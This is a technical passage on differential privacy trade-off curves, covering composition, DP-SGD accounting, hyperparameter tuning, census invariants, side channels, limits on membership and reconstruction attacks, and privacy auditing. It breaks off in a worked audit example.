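Saeidian and colleagues keep the stronger form of closure and also require δ to bound the probability of failure. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy meets only the closure requirement, and the probabilistic definition meets only the requirement on δ. They work with pointwise maximal leakage, which measures how much an output can multiply an attacker's expected gain, whatever the attacker's goal. In one example, the secret has four equally likely values. With probability 0.1 the output reveals the secret, a leakage of ln 4, and otherwise it leaks ln(10/9). Merging each revealing output with a low-leakage one gives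 two outputs that both leak ln(6/5), so the probability of leaking more than ln(10/9) rises from 0.1 to 1.

Their solution, the leakage envelope, takes the worst case over every program anyone could run on the output. They prove that ignoring a small bad set never works, because some program can raise the leakage arbitrarily close to the smallest value in that set. In the example, the envelope at δ = 0.1 is ln 4, as high as if the mechanism always revealed the secret. The envelope is hard to compute in general, so they derive upper and lower bounds.

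The same idea is much easier to apply to the privacy loss between two datasets. Merging all the outputs whose loss exceeds ε gives a single output whose loss still exceeds ε, so the worst program publishes only a yes or no. The closed failure probability is therefore the highest detection rate on the trade-off curve that is at least e^ε times the corresponding false alarm rate. For the clinic at ε = 1, this probability is 0.58, and publishing only the answer to "above 100.8?" almost exactly attains it.

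## What does not count as post-processing

The post-processing theorem covers only steps that use the private data solely through the published output. Some steps that look like harmless clean-up break this condition. A weaker guarantee often still holds, but finding it takes a separate calculation.

### Opening the files again

Suppose the clinic publishes its count with N(0,4) noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 2, so the release is 0.5-GDP. If ten analysts each run a program on that one figure, their combined output is still 0.5-GDP. If the clinic instead answers ten requests by adding fresh noise to the true count each time, an attacker can average the ten answers, which together have a weaker guarantee of 1.58-GDP. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the attacker detects Alice 13% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

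To calculate such losses, Dong and colleagues define a product of two trade-off curves. If f = T(P, Q) and g = T(P′, Q′), then

f ⊗ g = T(P × P′, Q × Q′),

where P × P′ stands for one independent draw from each distribution. This is the curve for an attacker who sees two outputs, both computed with Alice or both without her. By their composition theorem, if one mechanism is f-DP and a second is g-DP for every first output it might receive, then the two outputs together are (f ⊗ g)-DP. The second mechanism may depend on the first output, so an analyst can look at the 100.7 before deciding what to ask next. The bound cannot be improved in general, because it is exact when the second mechanism ignores the first output.

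Post-processing is a special case of composition. For a fixed first output, a program that reads nothing else behaves identically on both datasets, so its trade-off curve is 1 − α. The tensor product of f with this curve is f. If the later step has any other curve, it has used the private data.

For Gaussian noise the product has a simple form. Measure each figure in standard deviations from its mean without Alice, and plot the pair as a point in the plane. The point is centred on (0, 0) without Alice and on (μ₁, μ₂) with her. The noise spreads equally in every direction, so only the distance between the two centres matters:

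G_μ₁ ⊗ G_μ₂ = G_μ, with μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

Ten releases at 0.5 therefore give √(10 × 0.25) ≈ 1.58, and it takes four times as many releases to double μ.

Other curves change shape when multiplied. For example, randomised response might give the true answer with a 75% chance and be asked twice whether Alice is present. An attacker who guesses "present" only after two yeses has a false alarm rate of 1/16 and a miss rate of 7/16. An attacker who guesses "present" after at least one yes has a false alarm rate of 7/16 and a miss rate of 1/16. The curve has three segments, with slopes of −9, −1 and −1/9, so no single (ε, δ) pair can describe it. Exact calculation is intractable for long sequences of different mechanisms, so software approximates the curve numerically. Fernandes and colleagues consider the lack of simple composition laws outside specific mechanisms a significant drawback of f-DP,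 and they derive general laws for constructions such as random sampling.

### How DP-SGD's curve is computed

Each round of DP-SGD reads the training data again, so the theorem covers only the last step of a round, where the noisy average updates the parameters. If Alice's example is in the batch, the round has the curve G_{1/σ}. The example is in the batch with probability p = m/n, and otherwise the attacker can only guess. An attacker looking for her presence with false alarm rate α therefore has a miss rate of at least

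f_p(α) = p · G_{1/σ}(α) + (1 − p)(1 − α).

For an attacker testing for her absence, the curve is the inverse of this one. As in the earlier clinic example, a valid guarantee has to be convex and lie on or below both curves. Dong and colleagues write C_p(G_{1/σ}) for the highest such curve. The curve for T rounds is the product of T copies of it. This product covers an attacker who sees the model after every round, so it can overstate the privacy loss when the developer publishes only the final model.

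After many rounds with a small p, the product approaches G_μ, where

μ = p√T · √(2 · [e^(1/σ²) · Φ(3/(2σ)) + 3Φ(−1/(2σ)) − 2]).

Training on 60,000 images in batches of 256, with σ = 1 and 60 passes through the data, takes about 14,000 rounds and gives μ ≈ 0.87. If every round used Alice's image, μ would be about 119.

The Gaussian limit can understate the privacy loss. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports ε for one GPT-2 fine-tuning run under different methods. The stated guarantee was ε = 8, while composing the trade-off curves gave about 7.28 and the Gaussian limit gave 6.77.

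The extra privacy from sampling also depends on keeping the batches secret, and Dong and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not cover releasing the batch lists. With σ = 1 and 60 passes, an attacker with those lists could pick out the roughly 60 rounds that used Alice's image and ignore the others. The combined μ for those rounds is √60, or about 7.7. Releasing a training log that records the batches would therefore undo most of the protection.

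### Keeping the best of many runs

Developers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step, and publish the model that scores best. Picking the winner is post-processing of the whole list of models, so the privacy guarantee is that of all the runs composed. Counting only the winner's run is a mistake, even if only the winner is published.

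For example, suppose each run is private with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and produces a bad model with probability 0.73 if Alice is in the data and 0.27 if she is not. After ten runs, the best model is bad only if all ten are. That happens 4.4% of the time with Alice and 0.0002% of the time without her, a ratio of e¹⁰. So if the best model is bad, releasing it reveals as much about whether Alice is in the data as releasing ten bad models would. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, confirm that the ε for releasing the best of a fixed number of runs can be as large as the sum of the runs' ε values.

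Their remedy, which extends 2019 work by Liu and Talwar, is to make the number of runs random and secret. If the developer stops after each run with probability 0.1, there are still ten runs on average. A bad winner now has probability 21% with Alice and 3.5% without her. The ratio is 6, so the ε for that event is 1.8 instead of 10, since the winner may be bad simply because training stopped after a run or two.

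Liu and Talwar proved that this stopping rule, which gives the number of runs a geometric distribution, keeps the total privacy loss within 3ε, however many runs the developer expects. Papernot and Steinke showed that a family of distributions also gives bounds that don't depend on the expected number of runs, including one distribution with a bound of 2ε. They also derived bounds in Rényi differential privacy, which suits DP-SGD better, but these can grow with the logarithm of the expected number of runs.

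A procedure can come close to the factor of 3. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) constructs a run with three possible outcomes and ε = 1 for which the whole procedure has an ε of 2.96. The middling outcome wins only if the best outcome never turns up. When the developer expects many runs, its probability of winning is roughly proportional to its probability in a single run divided by the square of the best outcome's probability. One record can raise the middling outcome's single-run probability by a factor of e and lower the best outcome's by the same factor, so the ratio can grow by a factor of almost e³.

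Koskela, Redberg and Wang (2024), in *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection*, get tighter results by using the δ of a single run at every ε, which is equivalent to using its trade-off curve. In one of their examples, a 0.25-GDP run is repeated a geometrically distributed number of times. The table shows their bound for an average of 300 runs.

| What the developer publishes | ε at δ = 0.000001 |
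| --- | --- |
| A single run | 1.1 |
| The best of about 300 runs | 2.8 |
| All of exactly 300 runs | 29 |

General selection methods may have little room to improve. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) reports that the best known methods have a privacy loss bound slightly above 2ε when a single run has parameter ε and δ = 0. It also reports that a lower-bound argument by Liu and Talwar suggests reasonably accurate selection can't do much better. The paper studies a related task, stopping at the first candidate that is good enough. Its algorithm meets any chosen ε, but the gap between candidates it must accept and candidates it must reject widens as the list gets longer.

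A random number of runs is also inconvenient. Under the geometric distribution, the most likely number is one, which may leave the developer with a poor model. When Papernot and Steinke tuned a digit classifier, they got better results from a Poisson distribution, which clusters more tightly around its average. Koskela and colleagues propose the binomial distribution, which can cluster even more tightly.

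Tuning DP-SGD probably leaks less than the general bounds allow. Xiang and colleagues attacked the whole tuning procedure, using runs that each had ε = 4. With ordinary training data and a score the attacker did not choose, their attacks demonstrated an ε of only about 2. When the training set contained only a planted record and the attacker chose the score, they demonstrated an ε of 4.68. Because this exceeds 4, counting only the selected run does not give a valid guarantee, though a realistic attacker may gain little from the mistake. Xiang and colleagues also used f-DP to prove a better bound for DP-SGD than the general one.

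Developers who try only a few settings can instead count every run toward the privacy budget. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* reserves half of its μ for choosing a learning rate from a small grid, and this half covers all the candidates. Because the squares of the μ values add, the final training run can use √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the total μ. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes private tuning as still at an early stage.

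Another common practice is to tune hyperparameters without privacy and then train once with DP-SGD at the chosen settings. The final run's guarantee applies to training with fixed settings, so it doesn't cover what the chosen settings reveal about the data. Papernot and Steinke trained a simple classifier on 40 points and then added eight outliers, which changed the best value of its one hyperparameter. Anyone who saw that value could tell whether the outliers were there. They constructed this example to demonstrate the leak, and it involves eight records at once, so it shows that the leak exists but not how large it usually is.

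### Exact figures beside noisy ones

Suppose the clinic publishes its exact total of 101 and, for each diagnosis, a count with N(0,1) noise added. The exact total reveals Alice's presence to the receptionist, so the combined release's trade-off curve for detecting Alice's presence is zero everywhere.

Alice's diagnosis still has some protection. If two versions of the files differ only in her diagnosis, the total is 101 in both, so it doesn't help an attacker tell them apart. One diagnosis count goes up by one and another goes down by one, so the two output distributions are √2 standard deviations apart, and μ is about 1.41. The clinic can adjust the noisy counts to add up to 101 without weakening this guarantee, because the adjustment is the same function for both versions and the post-processing theorem therefore applies.

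The US Census Bureau made a similar choice in 2020. TopDown has to match certain counts exactly, which the Bureau calls invariants. These include state populations, which determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, housing-unit counts, and the number of occupied group quarters of each type, such as dormitories and prisons, in each block. The remaining guarantee compares only datasets that agree on all the invariants.

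Changing Alice's age or race, or moving her to another block in the same state, can leave every invariant unchanged, and for such changes the published tables keep the full trade-off curve of the noisy statistics. Moving her from Ohio to Texas changes two state totals, so no guarantee covers that comparison. In practice, the totals would reveal which of the two states she lives in only to somebody who knew exactly how many other people lived in one of them.

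Some protection returns if another person moves the other way, because the invariants then agree, but two records have changed. Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-GDP mechanism is kμ-GDP when k records change. With k = 2, if the noisy statistics were 0.5-GDP, an attacker's trade-off curve for telling which of the two people lived in Ohio would be at least G₁.

The guarantee compares only datasets that agree on every exact figure, or invariant, so each additional invariant removes some comparisons. If an agency published exact counts by block, age, sex and race, no two different datasets of those attributes would agree on them, and the guarantee would be empty however much noise the agency added elsewhere. A description of the guarantee is therefore incomplete if it gives the ε or μ of the noisy part without listing the invariants.

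### Noise on a real computer

The proofs so far treat noise as a real number. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so they can produce only some of the values in the range. Ilya Mironov showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012) that this can destroy the privacy guarantee.

Suppose a crude computer can generate noise only in multiples of 0.4. Without Alice, the clinic's figure can be 99.6, 100, 100.4, 100.8 and so on. With her, it can be 99.8, 100.2, 100.6, 101 and so on. The two lists have no number in common, so any published figure reveals whether her data was included.

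Real computers have much finer steps, but the steps are uneven. A standard way to draw Laplace noise is to take the logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1. The computer picks that number from a finite set, and the rounded logarithm skips some values that the computer could store. Adding 100 or 101 then gives two different sets of possible results. The sets overlap, but an output that belongs to only one of them reveals whether Alice is in the files. An attacker can check this from the last few digits of the published figure. Mironov found that all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available were vulnerable.

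The post-processing theorem still holds for the program's actual output, but the program does not have the trade-off curve of the textbook mechanism.

Mironov's repair rounds the noisy result to a grid whose spacing is at least the scale of the noise, and caps very large values. Rounding merges the outputs that could reveal the original value, and the resulting mechanism has a proven guarantee with a slightly larger ε. Another repair uses exact arithmetic to draw whole-number noise. Adding this noise to 100 or to 101 gives the same set of possible results. The Census Bureau used this kind of noise in 2020.

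### How long the answer takes

The time at which a figure is released may also depend on the data. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan described an extreme case in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (2011). Some systems run programs submitted by outside analysts and add noise to the results. A malicious analyst can write a program that pauses for a long time when it reaches Alice's record. The noisy answer is private, but the delay reveals that her record is in the data. Their defence gives the program a fixed amount of time for each record. If the program finishes early, the system waits, and if it runs over, the system stops it and substitutes a preset value.

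Whole-number noise can also cause a timing leak. Some methods draw it by repeating a random step until it fails, so larger noise takes longer. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues measured such delays in *Are We There Yet?* (2022) and used them to estimate the size of the noise. If the clinic publishes 103 and the delay shows that the noise was either 3 or −3, the true count must be 100 or 106. The receptionist already knows that it is 100 or 101, so it must be 100, and Alice is not a patient. Programmers can prevent this by using a method that always takes the same time, drawing the noise in advance, or holding every answer until a fixed moment.

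The attacker receives both the figure and the time. The figure is post-processing of this pair, so the post-processing theorem implies that the figure alone is no easier to attack than the pair. The theorem does not imply the converse, so a privacy proof for the figure does not limit what the pair reveals.

### Records and prompts outside the guarantee

A privacy guarantee covers only the change described by its definition of neighbours. Suppose the clinic counts visits instead of patients, adds N(0,1) noise, and defines neighbours as files that differ in one visit. The release is 1-GDP for a single visit, but removing all three of Alice's visits changes the count by three, so it is only 3-GDP for her. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an attacker can detect one visit 26% of the time and all three together 91% of the time. Three separate releases at μ = 1 would combine to only μ = 1.73 because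 each would have its own noise, whereas here one draw of noise covers all three visits. Protecting Alice's record also does not protect what other records contain about her, such as an entry that names her as somebody's emergency contact.

A privately trained model's guarantee also doesn't cover the prompts that people type into it. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8,000 text passages using DP-SGD, at ε values of 2, 4 and 8 with δ = 0.000001. Bell then fed the models 1,500 passages that were not in the training data and recorded each one's activation at the sixth layer, the list of numbers the model computes internally partway through. An attack that looked for the closest match among candidate passages found the right one every time, at all three values of ε.

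The attack picks a passage from a list and does not reconstruct unknown text. Its success is unsurprising, because an attacker who can run the model can compute the activation for every candidate, and the model adds no noise when it reads a prompt, so the right candidate matches exactly. The DP-SGD guarantee does not protect the prompt, because its neighbouring datasets differ in a training passage and the prompt is the same for both. The guarantee still covers the training passages, since the activations are post-processing of the weights and reveal no more about those passages than the weights do.

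Protecting the prompt requires a separate mechanism that adds noise to the activations. Bell tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer and Gaussian noise, and none both kept the model's top prediction unchanged at least half of the time and limited the attacker's match rate to half or less. A model that Bell designed and trained from scratch for this purpose met both conditions, but it predicted text less well than an ordinary model of the same size.

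## Limits on membership, attribute and reconstruction attacks

The trade-off curve directly limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether Alice's record is in the data. An insurer who already knows she is a patient may instead want her diagnosis (attribute inference) or her whole record (reconstruction). A guess at either is a computation on the published output, so by the post-processing theorem the same curve also limits how often the guess can be right.

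### From tests to events

Take any set E of possible outputs, and suppose an attacker says "present" exactly when the output falls in E. Let D contain Alice's record and let D′ be the same files without it. The false alarm rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ E], and the miss rate is 1 − Pr[M(D) ∈ E]. Under f-DP the miss rate is at least f of the false alarm rate, which rearranges to

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ 1 − f(Pr[M(D′) ∈ E]).

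Conversely, a mechanism that satisfies this inequality for every event and every pair of neighbours is f-DP. The best test compares the likelihood ratio to a threshold and randomizes when the two are equal, so it is a mixture of two deterministic tests. Each of those tests satisfies the inequality, and because f is convex, the mixture does too. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) prove both directions in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*.

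Under μ-GDP, an event with probability p on one dataset has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ) on a neighbouring dataset. For example, a clinic figure above 103 has probability 0.13% if Alice is not in the data and 2.3% if she is.

Let A be any program that turns M's output into a guess at Alice's diagnosis. By the post-processing theorem, A∘M is f-DP with the same f, so the inequality holds for A's guesses. If M is 1-GDP and A would guess "diabetes" 5% of the time with Alice's record left out, it guesses "diabetes" at most 26% of the time with her record included, whatever that record contains.

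### From a guess to a success rate

That inequality limits how often the attacker gives a particular answer. Kulynych and colleagues turn it into a limit on how often the answer is right.

The limits on attribute and reconstruction attacks assume a strong attacker like the one in the membership test, except that this attacker is unsure what Alice's record says and assigns a probability to each possible version. They also hold against weaker attackers and against one who planted some of the other records.

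Let "base" be the best success rate the attacker could reach without the output, by choosing one guess in advance. Then

success ≤ 1 − f(base).

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix one record z that Alice might have, and let w(z) be the chance that the attacker's program guesses z correctly when it reads a release without her record. By the event form, the program guesses z correctly on the real release with probability at most 1 − f(w(z)).
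2. Average over all the records Alice might have, weighted by the attacker's probabilities. The function 1 − f is concave, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average. The success rate is therefore at most 1 − f(average of w).
3. The average of w is the success rate of somebody who reads a release that does not depend on Alice's record. Such a release cannot help, so the average is at most base. Since 1 − f never falls as its input rises, the result follows.

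As an example of the second step, suppose Alice has one of two equally likely records, with w equal to 0 for one and 0.2 for the other. At μ = 1 the separate limits are 0 and 56%, which average 28%. The limit at the average w of 0.1 is 39%. Jensen's inequality therefore gives a looser limit here, but the formula needs only one number about the attacker.

A guess about Alice can count as right if it matches her diagnosis, matches her whole record, or comes within a chosen distance of her cholesterol reading. The attacker can also succeed by writing a description that fits Alice and nobody else in the files, which is known in EU data protection law as singling out. The table gives the limits for a 1-GDP release such as the clinic's.

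| Best guess without the release | Limit with the release | Largest rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 points |
| 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| 10% | 39% | 29 points |
| 31% | 69% | 38 points |
| 50% | 84% | 34 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The rise cannot exceed the largest value of 1 − f(α) − α, which is the total variation distance. For the clinic, this limit is 38 percentage points, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. Standard privacy software can compute it without computing the whole curve, because it equals the mechanism's δ at ε = 0.

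An attack on a rare secret can look harmless when its gain is measured in percentage points. If the best blind guess is right one time in a million, a 1-GDP release can raise the success rate to about 87 in a million, a rise of less than 0.01 percentage points. An attacker who tried this on a million people could then expect up to about 87 successes instead of one.

### Where the limit is exact and where it is loose

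Suppose the clinic publishes the number of patients in each of 1,000 postcodes, with independent N(0,1) noise on each count. Adding or removing Alice changes one count by one, so the release is 1-GDP under that definition of neighbours. An attacker who considers all postcodes equally likely for Alice should subtract the known patients from each count and name the postcode with the largest remainder. That guess is right about 1.7% of the time, just below the limit of 1.8%.

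The general limit can be much too high for a secret with two values. Suppose the clinic publishes its number of diabetic patients plus N(0,1) noise, and the attacker thinks Alice is as likely as not to be diabetic. The general limit on the attacker's accuracy is 84%. But the two possible distributions are one standard deviation apart, so the best rule, the midpoint rule, is right only 69% of the time.

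The general limit is loose here because the proof compares each candidate record with a release that lacks Alice's. It allows for two candidates that lie one standard deviation from that release in opposite directions, and so two from each other. When neighbours differ by a replaced record, the two candidate datasets are themselves neighbours, and Kulynych and colleagues compare them directly. If the attacker initially gives one value probability λ, then

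success ≤ 1 − min over α of [λα + (1 − λ)f(α)].

The minimum is b(λ), the smallest chance of a wrong verdict. Pandey and colleagues use it to rank pairs of distributions. At μ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 69%, which is the true value. At μ = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is 90.1%, compared with 98.9% from the general limit.

Kulynych and colleagues conjecture that the general limit is exact in some non-trivial setting, but leave finding an example to later work. A modified diabetes count is an example if neighbours differ by adding or removing one record. Suppose the clinic publishes the number of diabetic patients minus the number of non-diabetic patients, plus N(0,1) noise. Adding or removing Alice changes the total by one, so the release is 1-GDP. Switching her diagnosis changes the total by two, so an attacker who initially considers both diagnoses equally likely guesses correctly with probability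 Φ(1) ≈ 84%, which equals the general limit. Under replacement, the same release is only 2-GDP, and the general limit rises to 98%, while the sharper formula still gives 84%. How often the general limit is exact under replacement remains unclear.

The limit can also be loose because f describes the worst pair of neighbours, which an attacker may already have ruled out. In the cholesterol example, replacing one patient can move the average by up to 4, so noise with a standard deviation of 4 makes the released average 1-GDP. Suppose the attacker already knows that Alice's reading is between 180 and 220. Any reading in that range moves the average by at most 0.2, or 0.05 standard deviations, from where a reading of 200 would put it. A blind guess that is right 10% of the time can then improve only to 11%, not to the 39% that 1-GDP allows. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) bases a definition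 on this idea, in which neighbours differ by a replaced record within a set distance, and uses it to justify adding less noise.

### Census data and a fine-tuned language model

Earlier methods of turning privacy parameters into attack limits give higher limits. For the clinic's count, a formula that Balle, Cherubin and Hayes published in 2022 for zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a worst-case rise of 56 points, compared with 38 from the curve. In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) give a shorter proof of the f-DP limit and describe that limit as empirically the tightest known in many settings.

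The state-level data from the 2020 US Census have a guarantee of ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Kulynych and colleagues calculated the most that the release could raise any attacker's success rate, at the baseline most favourable to the attacker. The single (ε, δ) pair gives a bound of more than 99 percentage points, which is practically no limit. The method of Balle and colleagues, based on Rényi divergences, gives 73 points. The trade-off curve gives 52, using the f-DP analysis in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024). If that curve is symmetric, the worst case is an attacker whose success rate rises from 24% to 76%. Across the eight geographic levels of the release, from the nation down to the block, using the curve lowers the computed risk by up to a third.

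These limits come from calculations, not from attacks on the data. They assume that the two versions of the census agree on the totals the Bureau published exactly. A 52-point rise is large for any secret whose worst-case baseline is realistic.

A tighter calculation lets a developer add less noise for the same risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with DP-SGD to classify sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They trained for three passes through the data at five noise levels, with σ between 0.57 and 0.75, and calculated the worst-case rise in reconstruction success for each. Under the Rényi method, keeping that rise below 15 points required a noise level at which the model was 52% accurate. The trade-off curve allowed about 20% less noise, and the model was 70% accurate at that level.

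An accuracy of 52% on a two-way choice is close to guessing, so the older method had added so much noise that the model learned almost nothing. Gains are smaller when training tolerates noise better. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a risk target of 25 points, accuracy rose from 65% to 68%.

Kulynych and colleagues also simulated a system that answers statistical queries with Laplace noise, at ε = 0.2 per query. With a baseline of 10% and a permitted rise of 20 percentage points, their calculation allows 15 queries, while a standard software package's accounting allows 5.

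### Partial reconstruction

A success rate requires a rule for what counts as a correct reconstruction. Such a rule suits a password or a diagnosis better than a photograph, because an attacker who recovers a blurred but recognisable face may fail a strict test and still do harm. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) therefore put a lower limit on the attacker's average error. They use DP-SGD's sampling rates and noise levels to calculate how many bits of information training can reveal about one record, then combine this with an estimate of how unpredictable the records are to begin with.

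The result compares the best attacker's error with the error from ignoring the model and always guessing the average record. On four image datasets, the limits showed that some error was unavoidable even at ε above 10. The guarantee is an average over the population, so an unusual photograph could be easier to recover than the limit suggests.

Recovering a whole record usually takes far more leakage than detecting its presence. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that for records made of d independent numbers, reconstruction goes from impossible to feasible when ρ is roughly as large as d. With Gaussian noise, ρ is μ²/2, so for 1,000 numbers μ would have to be around 45 before reconstruction became feasible. Dong and colleagues consider that μ = 6 already gives almost no protection against membership inference. A mechanism with a very weak general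 guarantee can therefore still prevent full reconstruction of a complicated record, although it may not hide any single field in it.

### Several records about one person

The limits so far assume that Alice has one record. If she has k records, the event form, which compares neighbouring datasets, has to be applied k times, once for each record. An event with probability p on the dataset without her has probability at most g(p) = 1 − f(p) with one of her records, g(g(p)) with two, and so on. For μ-GDP, each application of g adds μ inside Φ, so the limit after k steps is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ). A μ-GDP mechanism is therefore kμ-GDP for a group of k records.

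Protection weakens quickly as Alice has more records. For a one-in-a-thousand guess at μ = 1 per record, the limit is 1.8% if she has one record, 14% if she has two, 46% if she has three and 97% if she has five.

Dong and colleagues prove that the repeated function cannot be improved in general. It gives a tighter bound than the usual rule, which multiplies ε by k. Under that rule, four records at ε = 0.25 each count as ε = 1. The repeated function instead stays within 0.005 of the curve for Laplace noise at ε = 1, which protects better than ε = 1 alone guarantees.

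The same rule makes the method nearly useless for limiting attacks on a dataset as a whole. If an attack's success depends on all 100 patients' records, a mechanism that is 0.1-GDP for each patient is guaranteed only to be 10-GDP for the group.

These limits therefore depend on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. Kulynych and colleagues point out that developers who train language models on internet text often cannot tell which documents concern the same person, so they protect single documents. If five documents repeat Alice's address, a limit calculated for one document does not apply to her. A clinic knows which visits belong to each patient, so it can count at most three visits per patient and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, which makes the count 1-GDP for each patient.

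### Facts about the whole population

Suppose a study adds enough noise to its published results to make them 0.1-GDP. Before reading it, an insurer thinks Alice has a 50% chance of having a certain condition. The insurer knows her symptoms, and the study shows that 95% of people with those symptoms have the condition, so the insurer can now guess correctly 95% of the time. Yet at μ = 0.1, the limit for a guess that starts with a 50% chance of being right is 54%.

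The insurer's result is consistent with the theorem, because base is defined for the strong attacker, who has read every record except Alice's. That attacker would already know about the 95%, and their limit is 96%. The release can add about one point to what the other people's data reveal about her, but it can add any amount to what an uninformed reader knew before.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, argue that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if the person's own record caused it. On this view, a study that linked smoking to cancer cannot have breached the privacy of a smoker born after it ended, even if that smoker pays more for insurance because of it. They propose comparing what an attacker infers from the actual release with what the same attacker would infer if a fixed, arbitrary record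 had replaced the person's own. The post *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* made a similar argument during the dispute over the 2020 Census.

Differential privacy also ensures that such findings hold beyond the dataset. Using Jensen's inequality in the same way, Kulynych and colleagues show that if a 1-GDP model has an average error of 1% on its training examples, its average error on new people from the same population is at most about 9%.

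The inference can still harm the smoker. An organisation that wants to prevent this would have to withhold the finding or restrict how insurers use it, because adding noise won't help if the finding remains readable.

### Choosing the baseline

An organisation that reports a limit for one baseline has to make an assumption about what attackers already know. Kulynych and colleagues warn that choosing too low a baseline could make a release look safe. For example, the clinic might report that nobody can guess a patient's postcode with more than a 1.8% chance of success, assuming that all 1,000 postcodes are equally likely. If an attacker can use a public register to rule out all but two of them, the limit is 84%.

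A clinic can also choose the wrong baseline by mistake. If one person in a thousand has a disease, the baseline for guessing a patient's status is 99.9%, not 0.1%, because an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right that often. For any yes-or-no question, the best blind guess is right at least half the time. The 0.1% figure is useful in the event form, where an attacker who wrongly calls 0.1% of healthy patients ill can identify at most 1.8% of those who are ill.

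A bound based on total variation distance avoids the choice, but it is far too loose for rare secrets. It would allow the chance of a correct guess to rise from one in a thousand to 38%.

A baseline can also be too high. Suppose half of the clinic's patients have the same blank record, and the rest each have one of 500 equally likely records. The best blind guess is "blank", which is right half the time, so the limit is 84%. An attack that recovered non-blank records 10% of the time would be alarming but well within that limit. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating the baseline for the particular attack.

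The proof above allows the same thing if it stops after Jensen's inequality. An attacker who names only unusual records is right at most 0.1% of the time on a release without Alice, so the limit for that attack is 1.8%. This limit depends on how the attack behaves, so the clinic cannot promise that it holds for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

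## What a privacy audit can and cannot show

Every limit on an attacker depends on the mechanism having the trade-off curve its designer claims. Sometimes the mechanism doesn't have that curve, because the program has a bug or the privacy proof covers a slightly different algorithm. A privacy audit tests the claim by attacking the mechanism, counting the attack's errors and comparing them with the claimed curve.

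### Why an audit can refute but not confirm

Everything the auditor computes from an output, including the score, the threshold and the verdict, is post-processing. By the post-processing theorem, the attack's true error rates lie on or above the mechanism's trade-off curve, and so on or above f if the mechanism is f-DP. If those rates lie below f, the mechanism is not f-DP, and the auditor does not have to show that the attack was good.

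Error rates above f do not prove that a privacy claim is true. Suppose the clinic claims that its count is 1-GDP, but a bug halves the noise, so the true μ is 2. An auditor who says "present" when the released count is above 100.5 gets both error rates down to 0.16, which exposes the bug because at least one of them would be 0.31 or higher if the claim were true. An auditor who says "present" whenever the second decimal is a 7 has a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a miss rate of 0.9, which is no better than guessing and does not reveal the bug.

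An audit can also miss a violation because it tests only one or a few pairs of neighbouring datasets, and the violation may be in another pair. It can miss rare failures too. If the clinic's program published Alice's whole record once in 10,000 runs, no Gaussian guarantee would hold, but an audit with 1,000 runs that include her would have a 90% chance of missing it.

An audit's confidence level limits how often it wrongly rejects a mechanism that satisfies its privacy guarantee. It does not limit how often the audit misses a violation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) is therefore wrong to state, as a general claim, that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured of it at the audit's confidence level. Raising the level to 99.999%, which the survey mentions for critical applications,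 makes auditors miss more violations because rejecting a guarantee then requires more evidence. The survey itself notes that a program that approves everything would satisfy its formal definition of a correct audit.

The survey recommends tight audits, in which the measured lower bound on the leak is close to the proved upper bound. A tight result shows that the attack was strong and that the proof overstates the leak only slightly, but only for the datasets and program that the auditor tested.

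### A standard audit

Suppose a company claims that its DP-SGD training program is 1-GDP. A standard audit goes like this:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, a planted record that should be easy to detect. For DP-SGD, a good canary has a gradient as long as the clipping allows, pointing in a direction that no other example uses.
2. Train 1,000 models without the canary and 1,000 with it, using fresh randomness each time.
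3. Give each run a score. An auditor who can see inside the training measures how far the noisy gradients point in the canary's direction. One who sees only the final model can use its error on the canary, which usually makes a weaker attack.
4. Say "present" when the score exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand on separate runs.
5. Count the false alarms and the detections, and put a confidence limit on each error rate.
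6. Convert the limits into a lower limit on μ or ε.

Say that the auditor counts 10 false alarms and 400 detections. The observed false alarm rate is 0.01 and the observed miss rate is 0.6. Solving β = G_μ(α) for μ gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β) = 2.33 − 0.25 ≈ 2.07.

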